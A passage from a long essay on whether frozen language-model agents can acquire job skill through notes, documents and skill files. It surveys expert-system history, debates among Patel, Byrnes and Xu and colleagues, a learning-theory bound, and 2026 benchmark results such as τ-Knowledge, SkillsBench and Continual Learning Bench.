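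These cases also can't show how often writing expertise down works, because people chose to write about them for being striking. Collins says the laser was probably an unusually good case for his argument, since the field was new and nobody had picked up the relevant tacit knowledge as a student. Eureka became famous at a time when many companies were building similar databases and few had much success. Cox notes that Xerox's own earlier attempts to collect the technicians' knowledge had failed, and that no published account properly explains why. XCON's success was partly luck. McDermott nearly started with another line of DEC computers, which had more than ten times as many components, and he thought that if he had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

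To calculate a success rate, researchers would need a list of attempts compiled regardless of outcome. Collins nearly had one for the TEA laser in Britain. He sent a questionnaire to every physics department, checked grant applications and searched for papers citing the original work, and he found no laboratory he had missed. But his list covers only seven laboratories and one device.

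## Arguments about what notes can do for a frozen model

XCON needed thousands of rules because it contained only the information about computers that its engineers had typed in. Before starting any job, a language model has already trained on more text about the trade than an employee could read in a lifetime. Some people conclude that the model already has the skill and lacks only the context, so good notes should be enough. Others think that a model whose weights never change will remain a beginner at anything its training did not cover. The two sides have argued mostly in essays, interviews and one mathematical proof, and they are often thinking of different kinds of work.

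### The model as an experienced hire

Proponents of notes compare a frozen model to a skilled worker who has just changed employers. The worker mainly lacks the new firm's context, most of which somebody could write down. A model with comparable skill would need the same information, and it can read hundreds of pages in minutes.

Programming best suits an agent that relies on written records. A new engineer may need months to learn a large codebase, while an agent can search it and read the parts it needs at the start of each task. The code is also a nearly complete record of what the software does, though not of why. Few other jobs leave such a complete record. If a colleague mentions over lunch that a customer is thinking of leaving, nobody writes it down, and an agent that reads only the files won't find out. A firm could record more of what its staff say, but they may object, and the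 recordings would still miss whatever people never mention.

Space is probably not the main limit. Suppose an agent handles ten tickets a day and writes a 200-token note about each, adding 2,000 tokens a day. If it reserves half of a one-million-token window for the work, the notes fill the other half after 250 working days, or about a year. After that, it can move older notes to external memory.

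Writing good notes is harder than storing them, because the agent has to work out what a fresh copy of itself would not know. To do that, it must distinguish what it learned on the job from what it learned in training. Developers can train this skill before release by having one copy write notes after a task, giving the notes to another copy, and rewarding the writer according to how well the reader does. Each new model could then be better at learning from notes, even though no model's weights change on the job.

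Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei expects in-context learning to fall somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning. Patel sets out a related part of the optimists' case in a later essay, *The next paradigm*. During training, models need about a million times as much data as people do to learn the same thing. But a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions, so the optimists care more about how capable the finished model is and how quickly it learns in use.

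The AI researcher Nathan Lambert goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the current course of AI progress. He expects researchers to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI rather than a better version of today's systems.

### Cells on a slide

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, questioned whether a model can start a job with all the skill it needs. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this made little sense if the companies expected models to learn on the job soon, because people don't rehearse every program they might have to use.

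One answer is that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model relearn it at every firm. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job consists of skills that only one company needs. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks this reply missed the point, because the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and her next small task would need another round of it.

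This is a better example than the saxophone because the work is all judgment and needs no special physical skill. It is also a clear case of skill that is useful mainly at one workplace. The biologist could write that real macrophages look grainier on her slides, but a newcomer would probably have to see many of them to know what she meant. But her notes could include pictures. An agent could load fifty labelled images into its context window and compare each new dot with them. Patel does not consider how well that would work, and it would be easy to test.

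He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares current training to a large-scale return of expert systems. Knowledge engineers used to turn specialists' reasoning into rules. AI companies now pay doctors and other specialists to write out questions, answers and reasoning, and then train models on them. If the comparison is right, these companies should have the same trouble with exceptions as McDermott, whose experts recalled them only when they saw the program make a mistake. But a trained model can handle some cases that resemble its examples without matching any of them, which XCON's rules could not do.

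Mowshowitz says companies train skills in advance because doing so works and learning on the job does not work yet. He also asks what would happen to on-the-job learning, even if it did work, when a new model replaces the old one every two months. A folder of notes survives the change, and a more capable successor may be able to tidy it up. Changes to the old model's weights would be lost unless the firm had kept the records they came from and could train the new model on them.

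A firm could also retrain a model regularly on what happens at work. People improve partly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning does something similar to a model. Models need many more attempts than people do, and they are worse at judging their own work reliably enough to learn from those judgments. These may be differences of degree that shrink as training methods improve. Patel's transcripts and clips look like good candidates for this kind of training, because his past corrections show what he wanted.

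Patel thought that the first systems sold as continual learners would appear within a year, but that they might take another five to ten to match people. He saw the slow adoption of AI as evidence that something important was missing. He cited Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how highly skilled immigrants manage to fit into a new economy at once. If models were like these immigrants, Patel argued, firms would adopt them even more readily than they hire people. But skilled immigrants both bring skill with them and pick up local context quickly, so the comparison doesn't show which of these the models lacked. Lawyers and security staff also have to approve new software before anyone can use it, however skilled the model is.

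### A textbook without the background

Byrnes (2026) doubts that notes can replace changes to the weights, at least for learning that goes deep. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* responds to Amodei's suggestion that longer context windows might provide continual learning. Byrnes thinks the suggestion treats the problem as losing track of information, when the harder part is building new knowledge. He argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert.

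To explain why, he imagines Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and told to design a cheaper laser sensor. Grog looks up a safety limit for pulsed lasers. He doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is, and the entries that explain those words use other words he doesn't know. He would have to study for years before the database was any use to him.

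Byrnes also proposes an experiment. Developers would train a model on text from which they had removed linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that builds on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. A model writes one token at a time, and its calculation for each token passes once through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. A human student can stop at each stage until it becomes familiar. The model, Byrnes says, looks at the textbook "with fresh eyes" for every token, so it has to get through all the stages again in one pass.

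In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, one reader objected that models can write down intermediate results. When a model writes a token and reads it back, its first layers can use what its last layers worked out, so the limit on steps applies to each token and not to a long piece of reasoning. The model also keeps the results of processing earlier text. If it has written a clear explanation of a matrix, those stored results can serve much the same purpose as updated weights for the rest of the session. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contained a clear explanation, and that anything the model adds is more text it must also make sense of in one pass. The reader replied that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to how it reads, and to look for another explanation when it notices that it hasn't understood.

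When they wrote, nobody had run the experiment. Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, his argument applies less to ordinary jobs than it first appears to. He grants that models already understand almost everything people have written down decently well, which is why they seldom look like Grog. He even thinks that a person who had read as much code as a model has could do METR's eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. A 15-year-old lacks both the skill and the context, whereas the optimists compare a model to the 35-year-old expert in her first week at a new firm, who lacks only the context.

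How much notes can help therefore depends largely on how many new ideas in a job build on one another. A support engineer has to learn the six phases of a GitLab ticket, but a sentence or two about each is enough. A billing system that a firm has patched for 20 years may be closer to linear algebra, because an engineer can't understand one odd module until she understands three others. Byrnes thinks models are likely to fail on private codebases of this sort. His impressions date from early 2026, and models have become much better at programming since.

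### The frozen novice

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, try to make the case against relying on notes mathematically precise. They separate changes to a model's weights from changes to the text it reads. They point out that someone who writes a lesson in a diary benefits only if the situation reminds her to look and she opens the diary, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson has it with her everywhere. An agent that only adds to its notes begins every session with the same weights, which they call the frozen novice problem.

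The word "novice" refers to research on physics students, which found that beginners sort problems by visible features, such as an inclined plane, while experts sort them by the principle involved, such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues argue that collecting more solved problems does not produce this shift, and they cite complementary learning systems theory to argue that it requires slow changes in the brain's connections. But a model trained on physics can already sort problems by principle, so it is hardly a novice in physics. The comparison fits better for material that was missing from the model's training. Xu and colleagues' examples include clinical protocols introduced after training ended and the legal conventions of a particular firm.

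They accept that an agent with notes may improve a great deal. Only the model's performance without the notes has to stay the same, by the definition of frozen weights, and an employer has little reason to take the notes away. The diary suggests a more practical worry, that the agent may have the right note and fail to open it.

Their theorem concerns how much experience each method needs. Suppose a product has k optional features, and a support agent has to predict whether any two of them will clash. There are k(k − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. The agent's notes list the pairs that customers have already tried, and for those it looks up the answer and is always right. For any other pair it reads similar cases and reasons as well as it can. Xu and colleagues assume that its accuracy on these new pairs never rises above some cap, a. If the notes cover a share s of all pairs, then at best

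overall accuracy = s + (1 − s) × a

With a cap of 60% and a target of 90%, the notes have to cover three-quarters of the pairs, because 75% + 25% × 60% = 90%. For any target t above the cap, the rule is

pairs needed in the notes ≥ (t − a) ÷ (1 − a) × k(k − 1) ÷ 2

A model that trains on the same examples may need fewer of them if a simple enough rule lies behind the answers. Suppose each feature puts a certain load on the server, and two features clash when their loads add up to more than the server can take. The model then has to learn only k loads, one for each feature. A standard result in learning theory gives the number of examples that is enough for a suitable learner:

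examples needed in training = C × [d × ln(1 ÷ (1 − t)) + ln(1 ÷ f)] ÷ (1 − t)

Here d measures the complexity of the family of possible rules and is roughly k for the loads, f is the chance that training misses the target, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The table uses a target of 90%, sets f to 5% and C to 1, and shows what happens to the notes under two caps.

| Features | Pairs | Pairs needed in notes, cap 60% | Pairs needed in notes, cap 85% | Examples needed in training |
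|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 143 | 64 | about 490 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 1,512 | 672 | about 1,500 |
| 200 | 19,900 | about 14,900 | about 6,600 | about 4,600 |

With 20 features, training has no advantage, because by the formula it needs more examples than there are pairs, and writing down every pair would be easier. At the lower cap, the two methods need the same number of examples at about 64 features, and with 200 features the notes need more than three times as many as training. The gap widens because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features, while the number of loads grows only linearly.

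The crossing point depends heavily on the assumptions. It would come at about 248 features if C were 4, and at about 18 if C were one quarter. The cap matters just as much, because even with 200 features, training loses its advantage once the agent can get about 87% of new pairs right.

Agents can also collect examples faster than a person can. At ten tickets a day, each about a different pair, one worker would take 460 days to see 4,600 pairs and almost 1,500 days to see 14,900. A hundred copies of an agent working for the same firm and writing to the same file would see 14,900 in 15 days. The difference between the two methods is about four years of work for a person and about ten days for the hundred agents.

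### When the bound disappears

The theorem sets no minimum if the model can work out the rule or is told it. A single note that explains the loads and lists all 200 would let a frozen model answer all 19,900 pairs by addition. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply once the agent's accuracy on new pairs reaches the target.

The theorem assumes that reading the training examples would not be enough for a frozen model, even though they could all fit in its context window. If each example takes 20 tokens, the 4,600 examples that training needs would fill less than a tenth of a one-million-token window. Only measuring the cap for a particular kind of work can show whether the assumption holds there. Xu and colleagues gave a more general argument for why a cap should exist, but withdrew part of it in a revised version. They did so because two different rules can give the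 same answer in nearly every case, so a model that settles on the wrong one may still make very few mistakes.

They also cite Norman Paulsen's finding that models with windows of 128,000 tokens stopped making good use of extra text at around 20,000. Such a model could not have learned much from thousands of examples at once. Current windows are several times as large, but window size is a poor guide to how much of the contents a model can use together.

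If features clash for no common reason, the pairs that customers have tried can't be used to predict the others, and training has no advantage because there is no rule to learn. Each pair is a separate piece of context that is well suited to a file, where someone can correct or delete an entry without affecting anything else. If there is a rule and an engineer can state it, one note is enough. Training should be clearly better only where the examples follow a rule that nobody can put into words and that a model can learn from practice but not work out by reading. This is close to a definition of tacit knowledge, and the biologist's eye for macrophages may be an example. More capable models should be able to work out more rules by reading, which would leave less for training to add.

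Xu and colleagues did not test their claim on a leading model, and other researchers' comparisons of notes and training have had mixed results, some favoring notes and others favoring training. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment in which an agent works in one field for many sessions, meets each concept only on its own, and then faces questions that combine them. The experiment would compare stored cases, written summaries of rules, further training, and a mixture of these, all with the same base model and the same budget. If a frozen model with notes consistently performed as well as one whose weights could change, they would give up their claim about performance in that field.

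They want agents to keep using notes in the meantime. They think companies were right to release agents that rely on notes, because people can inspect, limit and delete a stored note, while a bad change to the weights is harder to find and undo. They would add a separate process that trains selected lessons into the weights, with tests before each update and a way to reverse it. They say that nobody has yet made such a process reliable for the largest models, and that it may cause a model to lose abilities it had.

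### Procedures stored as code

Xu and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an arithmetic example that also shows how an agent can get around it. The hidden rule multiplies two numbers, adds a secret constant, and keeps the remainder after division by a prime number. One solved example is enough to find the constant. If the prime is 101 and the answer for 12 and 15 is 90, then 12 × 15 = 180, which leaves a remainder of 79, so the constant is 11. They argue that stored examples would still have to cover most pairs, because frozen models are bad at this kind of arithmetic. But an agent that knows the form of the rule and can run code can find the constant, save a one-line program to do the arithmetic, and get every pair right from then on.

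People can't usually turn an instruction into reliable performance so directly. Anderson's expense clerk had to practise before she could apply the policy at a glance, and people who received the best rule for the sugar factory hit the target only about half as often as it allows. An agent could save that rule as

workforce = (last output + target) ÷ 2, rounded to a whole number

and would do as well as the rule allows from its first session, with no practice by either the agent that wrote it or the copy that runs it.

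*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of research on how models keep improving, therefore treats both the weights and the harness, meaning the software around a model, as places where capability can build up. Human workers write scripts too, but an agent already does most of its work through text and commands, and it can write a program in minutes. It might as well automate a task that comes up three times a month, which a busy support engineer won't do.

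Code helps only with the parts of a job that somebody can specify exactly. A script can restart a server, but someone still has to judge whether a restart is safe when a customer's account of the fault doesn't fit the log. Xu and colleagues point out that Voyager, an agent that saves what it learns as programs, still has to rely on the same frozen model when it needs to combine those programs in a new way. Saved programs also go out of date, as XCON's rules did. A script that converts a customer's dates will keep running after the customer changes the format, and may fill the database with wrong dates. A person converting them by hand would probably notice the change.

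An agent that can program can also train a small, separate model and save it as a tool. In the biologist's laboratory, it could write the code for a macrophage classifier, train it on slides she had labelled, and run it on each new slide. Patel objected that building a training pipeline for each small task is not worthwhile. That was a fair point when people had to build the pipelines, but it is weaker as agents do more of the building. The large model's weights would stay frozen, but the agent would have gained something very like skill, and Xu and colleagues would count the classifier as learning because it was trained on experience. The biologist would still have to label enough slides, and label new ones if the laboratory changed its stain.

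## Experiments that give agents the facts or the procedure

In 2026, several teams gave frozen models either written facts and rules for a job or written step-by-step procedures, then counted what the models still got wrong. None of the agents had practised the job beforehand.

### Customer support at an invented bank

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as support staff at a fictional bank, so no model could have learned its rules in training. The bank has 698 documents, or about 195,000 tokens, on topics such as savings rates, card fees and lost wallets. In each of 97 tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in the bank's database. It passes only if the final database is exactly right. An average task requires 19 documents and nine or ten actions. Some actions use tools that only the documents mention, so an agent that misses the right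 document cannot finish the task.

Without any documents, the models passed about 2% of the tasks on average. That score comes from two tasks that only check whether the agent avoids inventing an answer. The table shows how two leading models of early 2026 did with the documents.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 698 documents in its context window | about 12% | not tested |
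| A way to search the documents | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| Only the documents the task needs, in its context window | 32.7% | 39.7% |

GPT-5.2 did worse when it was given every document than when it had to search for them. This fits Paulsen's finding that models stop making good use of extra text long before the context window is full.

Reviewers had worked through each task by hand using only the documents in the last row, so a perfect score is possible. If we take 100% as the experienced worker's score, Opus 4.5 fell 75 points short when it searched. Supplying those documents closed 15 points, or 20%, of that gap. For GPT-5.2, it closed 10% of the gap.

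These shares understate how much the documents help, because an agent that can search them already has access to the bank's notes. Models passed 2% of the tasks without documents. From that starting point, search closed about 23% of the gap to a perfect score for Opus 4.5, and providing the right documents closed about 38%. Real bank staff would also make mistakes, so the gap between agents and staff is smaller than the gap to a perfect score. If experienced clerks passed 80% of the tasks, the 20% share would become 27%.

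The remaining 60 points are partly due to general unreliability, not only to skill that the agent never had a chance to practise. Opus 4.5 passed 26 tasks on all four attempts. Its other 50 passes came from the remaining 71 tasks, so it must have passed at least 17 of those on some attempts but not others, and failed at least 21 on every attempt. On the inconsistent tasks, it had the facts and enough ability to pass, but still failed at least once. Practice tends to make people more consistent too, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the 60 points practice would recover.

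Shi and colleagues also sorted the failures across all their set-ups by cause. In one task, a customer claimed that the bank had approved all his disputes and asked for his money. Many agents paid him, even though the system showed that a disputed payment was still under review. In another task, the customer wanted to dispute a payment and raise his credit limit. The bank automatically refuses a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent needed to request the increase first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them.

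An experienced clerk has probably learned from mistakes to watch for both problems. But the bank could also warn a newcomer in one line, such as "check the status of a dispute before paying it". The documents already contained the facts behind that advice, but not necessarily the advice. Similarly, in the sugar-factory experiments, a rule about what to do helped people far more than lessons on how the factory behaved. Better notes may therefore close some of the gap that remains after an agent has all the facts.

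Newer models do somewhat better on these tasks. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 passed 24.8% with a keyword search before it had any notes of its own, while Sonnet 4.5 had passed 16.8% with the same kind of search.

### A wiki built by agents

No employer can pick out the right 19 documents before each customer calls, but it can organise its documents in advance. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments in which agents did this themselves. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the results.

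The largest experiment used the archive of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought that May. It holds about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, 420 times what fits in a one-million-token context window. Agents running Claude Opus 5 explored the files and wrote a wiki of linked pages. In later sessions they merged duplicate pages and checked the wiki's claims against the original files. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the archive and graded the answers against lists of criteria.

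| What the agent could use | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions of work | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the early wiki | 54% |
| Search and the finished wiki | 61% |

The additional sessions greatly helped an agent that had only the wiki. This supports the economists Cowan, David and Foray, who expected notes to become more useful as people spend more on writing them. But an agent that could search the files gained only seven points from the same sessions. Search alone missed 47 points, and adding the finished wiki recovered 8 of them, or 17%. With only 25 questions, eight points is about two questions' worth, so the true benefit could easily be larger or smaller.

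The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question when agents used it with search. Whether it saves tokens overall depends on how many questions people ask. If each of the 128 sessions had used a million tokens, for example, it would take 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as the sessions used.

机器之心 compares an agent with the early wiki to a new employee and an agent with the finished wiki to an experienced one. The second comparison overstates what the agent knows, because an experienced employee at Stainless would also know things that nobody had put in the files, and the experiment tested only knowledge of the files.

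Anthropic also tried wikis on legal work, using a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. One test had 24 questions about a merger. More than half required information from several documents, and many required judgment or arithmetic. Agents that used a wiki scored 87%, compared with 73% for agents that only searched, which closed 52% of the gap to a perfect score. The wiki's pages already combined facts that an agent would otherwise have to collect again for each question.

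On another task, a single document usually contained the information the answer was graded on, and the wiki did not clearly help. In one case, the agents turned ten documents into 68 pages that took up 1.77 times as much space as the originals, so the wiki was no easier to read than the documents it was supposed to summarise.

A third task, about a company takeover, depended on the exact terms of a set of contracts. Several agents building a wiki wrote to one shared table of terms at the same time and overwrote each other's entries. A brief based on this wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts on the grader's list. Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions for building the wiki, much as McDermott had improved XCON. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and the score rose.

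### Learning from an unfamiliar text

Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University removed the search and the customer conversation, leaving only the problem of learning from a text. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, collected 500 texts whose contents models were very unlikely to have met in training, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a new product. Experts then wrote 1,899 tasks that a model could do only by using the text. (Continual Learning Bench, a test of agents' memory, has the same abbreviation.)

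GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks with the text and less than 1% without it. The average across the ten models with the text was 17.2%. The texts therefore closed a little under a quarter of the gap between GPT-5.1's score without them and a perfect score.

The scoring makes the models look worse than they might look to a manager. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer fails if it misses one. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 25% of the tasks. The misses probably cluster, so some answers are nearly right and others miss many criteria. In one example, a model had to plan a drone delivery from a software manual. It correctly refused to use a command that was not in the manual, but it left out a required safety request and the flight details, and met two of the four criteria.

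The criteria were mostly fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of a large sample of them to the task or its text, and found only 0.4% that a reader could not have derived from either. It also tried twelve methods meant to help models find, reorganise or check information, which did little better than giving the model the whole text. The models therefore had the material but did not use it properly. When GPT-5.1 failed, it had overlooked something in the text 55% of the time and misapplied something 62% of the time, often both in the same answer.

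The legal tasks come closest to separating context from skill. In some, the model has to find the relevant provision in a set of rules and apply it, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of these. In others, it has to give legal advice, which involves working out who the parties are, weighing the evidence and reaching a judgment. All the models did much worse on these, and Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower. We would expect this if models can get rules from a text but not the skill of judging a case. But the two groups of tasks used different texts, and giving advice may be harder for lawyers as well as for models.

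The models did worst when the text contained data or a simulated world and they had to work out the underlying rules themselves, solving 11.8% of these tasks on average. Xu and colleagues had assumed that a frozen model can work out only so much of a rule from examples, and these scores suggest the limit was low for most models in early 2026. The limit also varied with the kind of data. GPT-5.1 solved 31% of the tasks based on experiments and 17% of those based on observations.

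### Procedures written by experts

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested how much skill files (written procedures, sometimes with code) help agents on 87 professional tasks, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours. Contributors based the files on their own experience or on public collections, and reviewers rejected files that gave away a task's answer.

Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate rose from 33.9% without the files to 50.5% with them. That increase is about 25% of the gap between the success rate without the files and a perfect score. Li and colleagues also calculate this ratio, which they took from research on physics teaching.

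In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Agents that chose their own methods succeeded 1.9% of the time. Agents given a file that named the statistical method the US Geological Survey uses, and explained how to run it, succeeded 68.5% of the time. The method is textbook knowledge rather than context or skill, since people who study floods use it everywhere and agents could apply it as soon as they had read about it.

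The benefit varied by field.

| Field | Without files | With files | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 50% |
| Media production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 27% |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 21% |
| Industrial systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 21% |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 19% |
| Finance | 19.1% | 33.3% | 18% |
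| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 18% |

Li and colleagues think the files helped most where training had taught the models least about the procedure. That would explain the modest gain in software engineering, though the low score in finance suggests that models there lacked something the files did not provide.

How much the files helped depended heavily on the model. In the same agent software and with the same files, GPT-5.5 passed 67.3% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, passed 20.1%. The files closed a third of GPT-5.5's gap but only 5% of the smaller model's. Neither model had practised these tasks on a job, so such practice cannot explain this difference. A more capable model might therefore close much of the gap that remains after an agent has good notes, without any on-the-job learning. The software around the model also matters. With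 the files, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of the tasks in Claude Code but 53.1% in OpenHands.

Agents did worse with the files on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because the file prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. The average gain was about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length files, but only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest files. Those five tasks may have been unusual, so this is only weak evidence that long files are worse.

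In these tests, the right files were already in the agent's workspace, and agents usually opened them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 of the same tasks but made the files harder to find. Success fell substantially once agents had to choose which files to load from a set that included irrelevant ones. In the hardest versions, they had to search a collection of about 34,000 files. An employer with a large library of procedures faces the same problem, even if each file is good.

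### Skill files written by the model

Writing these files takes experts' time, so Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could write its own. In one session, the model looked at the task and wrote a file without solving the task. In a fresh session, it then tried the task with that file.

| Agent | No files | Its own files | Experts' files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
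| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own files than with none. In the first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, the average loss was only 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skill files.

Part of the loss was unrelated to the files' contents. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI in detail, and in ten of them the agent never opened its file. Claude Code sometimes spent so much effort writing the file that too little was left for the task. Some of the files were also wrong. For a task about measuring vital signs by radar, the experts' file included instructions for checking the result in several ways. The model's own file replaced these checks with a script whose limits were so loose that it accepted an implausible reading.

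The model had to write each file before trying the task, so it could record only what it already knew or guessed. People in the sugar-factory experiments also gave their partners poor instructions at first, and gave useful ones only some time after their own performance had improved.

The model's clearest success came on a task about a web page whose parts jumped around as it loaded. Claude Code solved it every time with its own file and never with the experts' file. The model had written its file in the workspace later used for the test, and the file listed the exact components causing the problem. Li and colleagues count this as a leak because the file effectively gave the answer. But the file would be useful to an employer whose web page had the same fault again.

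## Experiments in which agents learn from their own notes

Models that wrote their own skill files for SkillsBench had to write them before trying the task, and they did worse with the files than without them. A new support engineer usually handles a ticket, finds out whether her fix worked, and then writes down what she wishes she had known. In 2026, several teams let agents with frozen weights do the same. Each agent worked through a series of tasks and could carry its records from one task to the next, but nobody told it which facts would matter later.

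### Six jobs with hidden regularities

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It has 301 problems in six domains: fixing bugs in code, answering questions about a database, monitoring radio signals, forecasting furniture sales, estimating how long patients with an invented disease survive, and playing poker. The problems in each domain share patterns that an agent should be able to discover only by working on them, such as how a particular opponent bets. Two or three experts reviewed each domain to check that the work was realistic and that experience ought to help.

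In the database domain, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. The researchers abbreviated the column names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. Suppose the question is how many electronics purchases are verified. An agent that has learned that electronics are group "g2" and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases can answer with one query and score 0.93. An agent without this knowledge needs two or three queries and scores 0.87 or 0.80.

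After question 20, the researchers change the database, as a firm might when it updates its software. They rename one table and split a date column in two. They also add a column with updated electronics prices but leave the old column in place. An agent that relies on its notes will find a believable price in the old column and get no error message.

To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system on the same problems with and without its earlier experience. They then calculated

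gain = (reward with experience − reward without) ÷ (highest possible reward − reward without)

This is the share of the gap that notes close, using the highest possible reward instead of the experienced worker's result. On the database questions, for example, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without, a gain of (0.551 − 0.205) ÷ (1 − 0.205), or 44%. The average includes the first few questions, when the agent had little experience to use, so it understates how well the agent was doing by the end.

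### Keeping everything or taking notes

Sonnet 4.6 had the best average gain across the six domains, 25.4%, with no memory system, just the full record of its earlier problems in its context window. The same model gained 18.2% when it instead had a notepad that it updated as it worked and reread at every step. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost twice as much to run as the best system. Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the full record in context works better than using systems designed to manage memory.

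The table divides Sonnet 4.6's two results by domain, using the total scores that Asawa and colleagues report.

| Domain | What there is to learn | Gain with full history | Gain with notepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | How fast demand for each group of products grows | 71% | 75% |
| Database questions | Table names, units and other quirks | 25% | 11% |
| Radio monitoring | Which channels are in use, including silent ones | 24% | 23% |
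| Bug fixing | Where things are in the code and how to run the tests | 23% | 8% |
| Patient survival | Which traits matter, across five differently coded studies | 7% | 16% |
| Poker | How each opponent plays | 3% | −25% |

Poker accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference between the two averages. Without it, the full history would average 30% and the notepad 27%. The poker opponent changes four times in 120 hands, which may explain why the notepad did so much worse there. For example, one opponent never folds, so the agent should never bluff against it. A note saying so would lose money against another opponent, which folds far too often.

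Mem0, a system that extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, also did better than the general conclusion suggests. With GPT-5.4 it gained 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for GPT-5.4 with its full history. Mem0 was ahead on database questions (36% against 24%) and bug fixing (27% against 7%), where the agent often needs only one or two facts. It was behind on radio monitoring (20% against 38%), where the analyst has to report all 13 channels every time and ten retrieved memories may not cover them.

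A full history has an advantage over notes because nobody has to decide in advance what will be useful. But it only works while everything fits in the context window. The longest series in the benchmark has 120 problems, and an agent handling ten tickets a day would reach that number in 12 days. An agent that stays in a job for a year will have to leave out some of its history.

A more capable model did not necessarily learn more. With its full history, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. The code repositories were public, so the models may already have known something about them, which would have left them less to learn from experience.

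### What successive models wrote down

In late November 2026, the public leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the original 12 systems. It had no human scores, although Snorkel AI was working on some. Anthropic had run newer models on the database questions and looked at what they wrote.

In Anthropic's version, each question began in a fresh session, and the agent could carry over only a folder of notes. After answering, it saw the correct answer and could add to the folder. Suppose an agent reports that the average pair of headphones costs $4,999 and learns that the correct answer is $49.99. It could record the mistake, guess that the price column is in cents, check the guess against a few products, and save a rule to divide by 100.

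According to 机器之心, the models differed in how many of these steps they completed. Sonnet 4.6 stopped at the guess, so its folder filled with scattered files of untested ideas. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled its answers as confirmed once it had seen the correct ones, and wrote corrections when it had been wrong. Opus 5 was the first to complete all the steps. Most of its entries contained a rule, how it knew the rule was right, answers to earlier questions, and warnings about mistakes it had made.

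*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the experiments, gives the average scores.

| Model | Without notes | With its own notes | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 60% |

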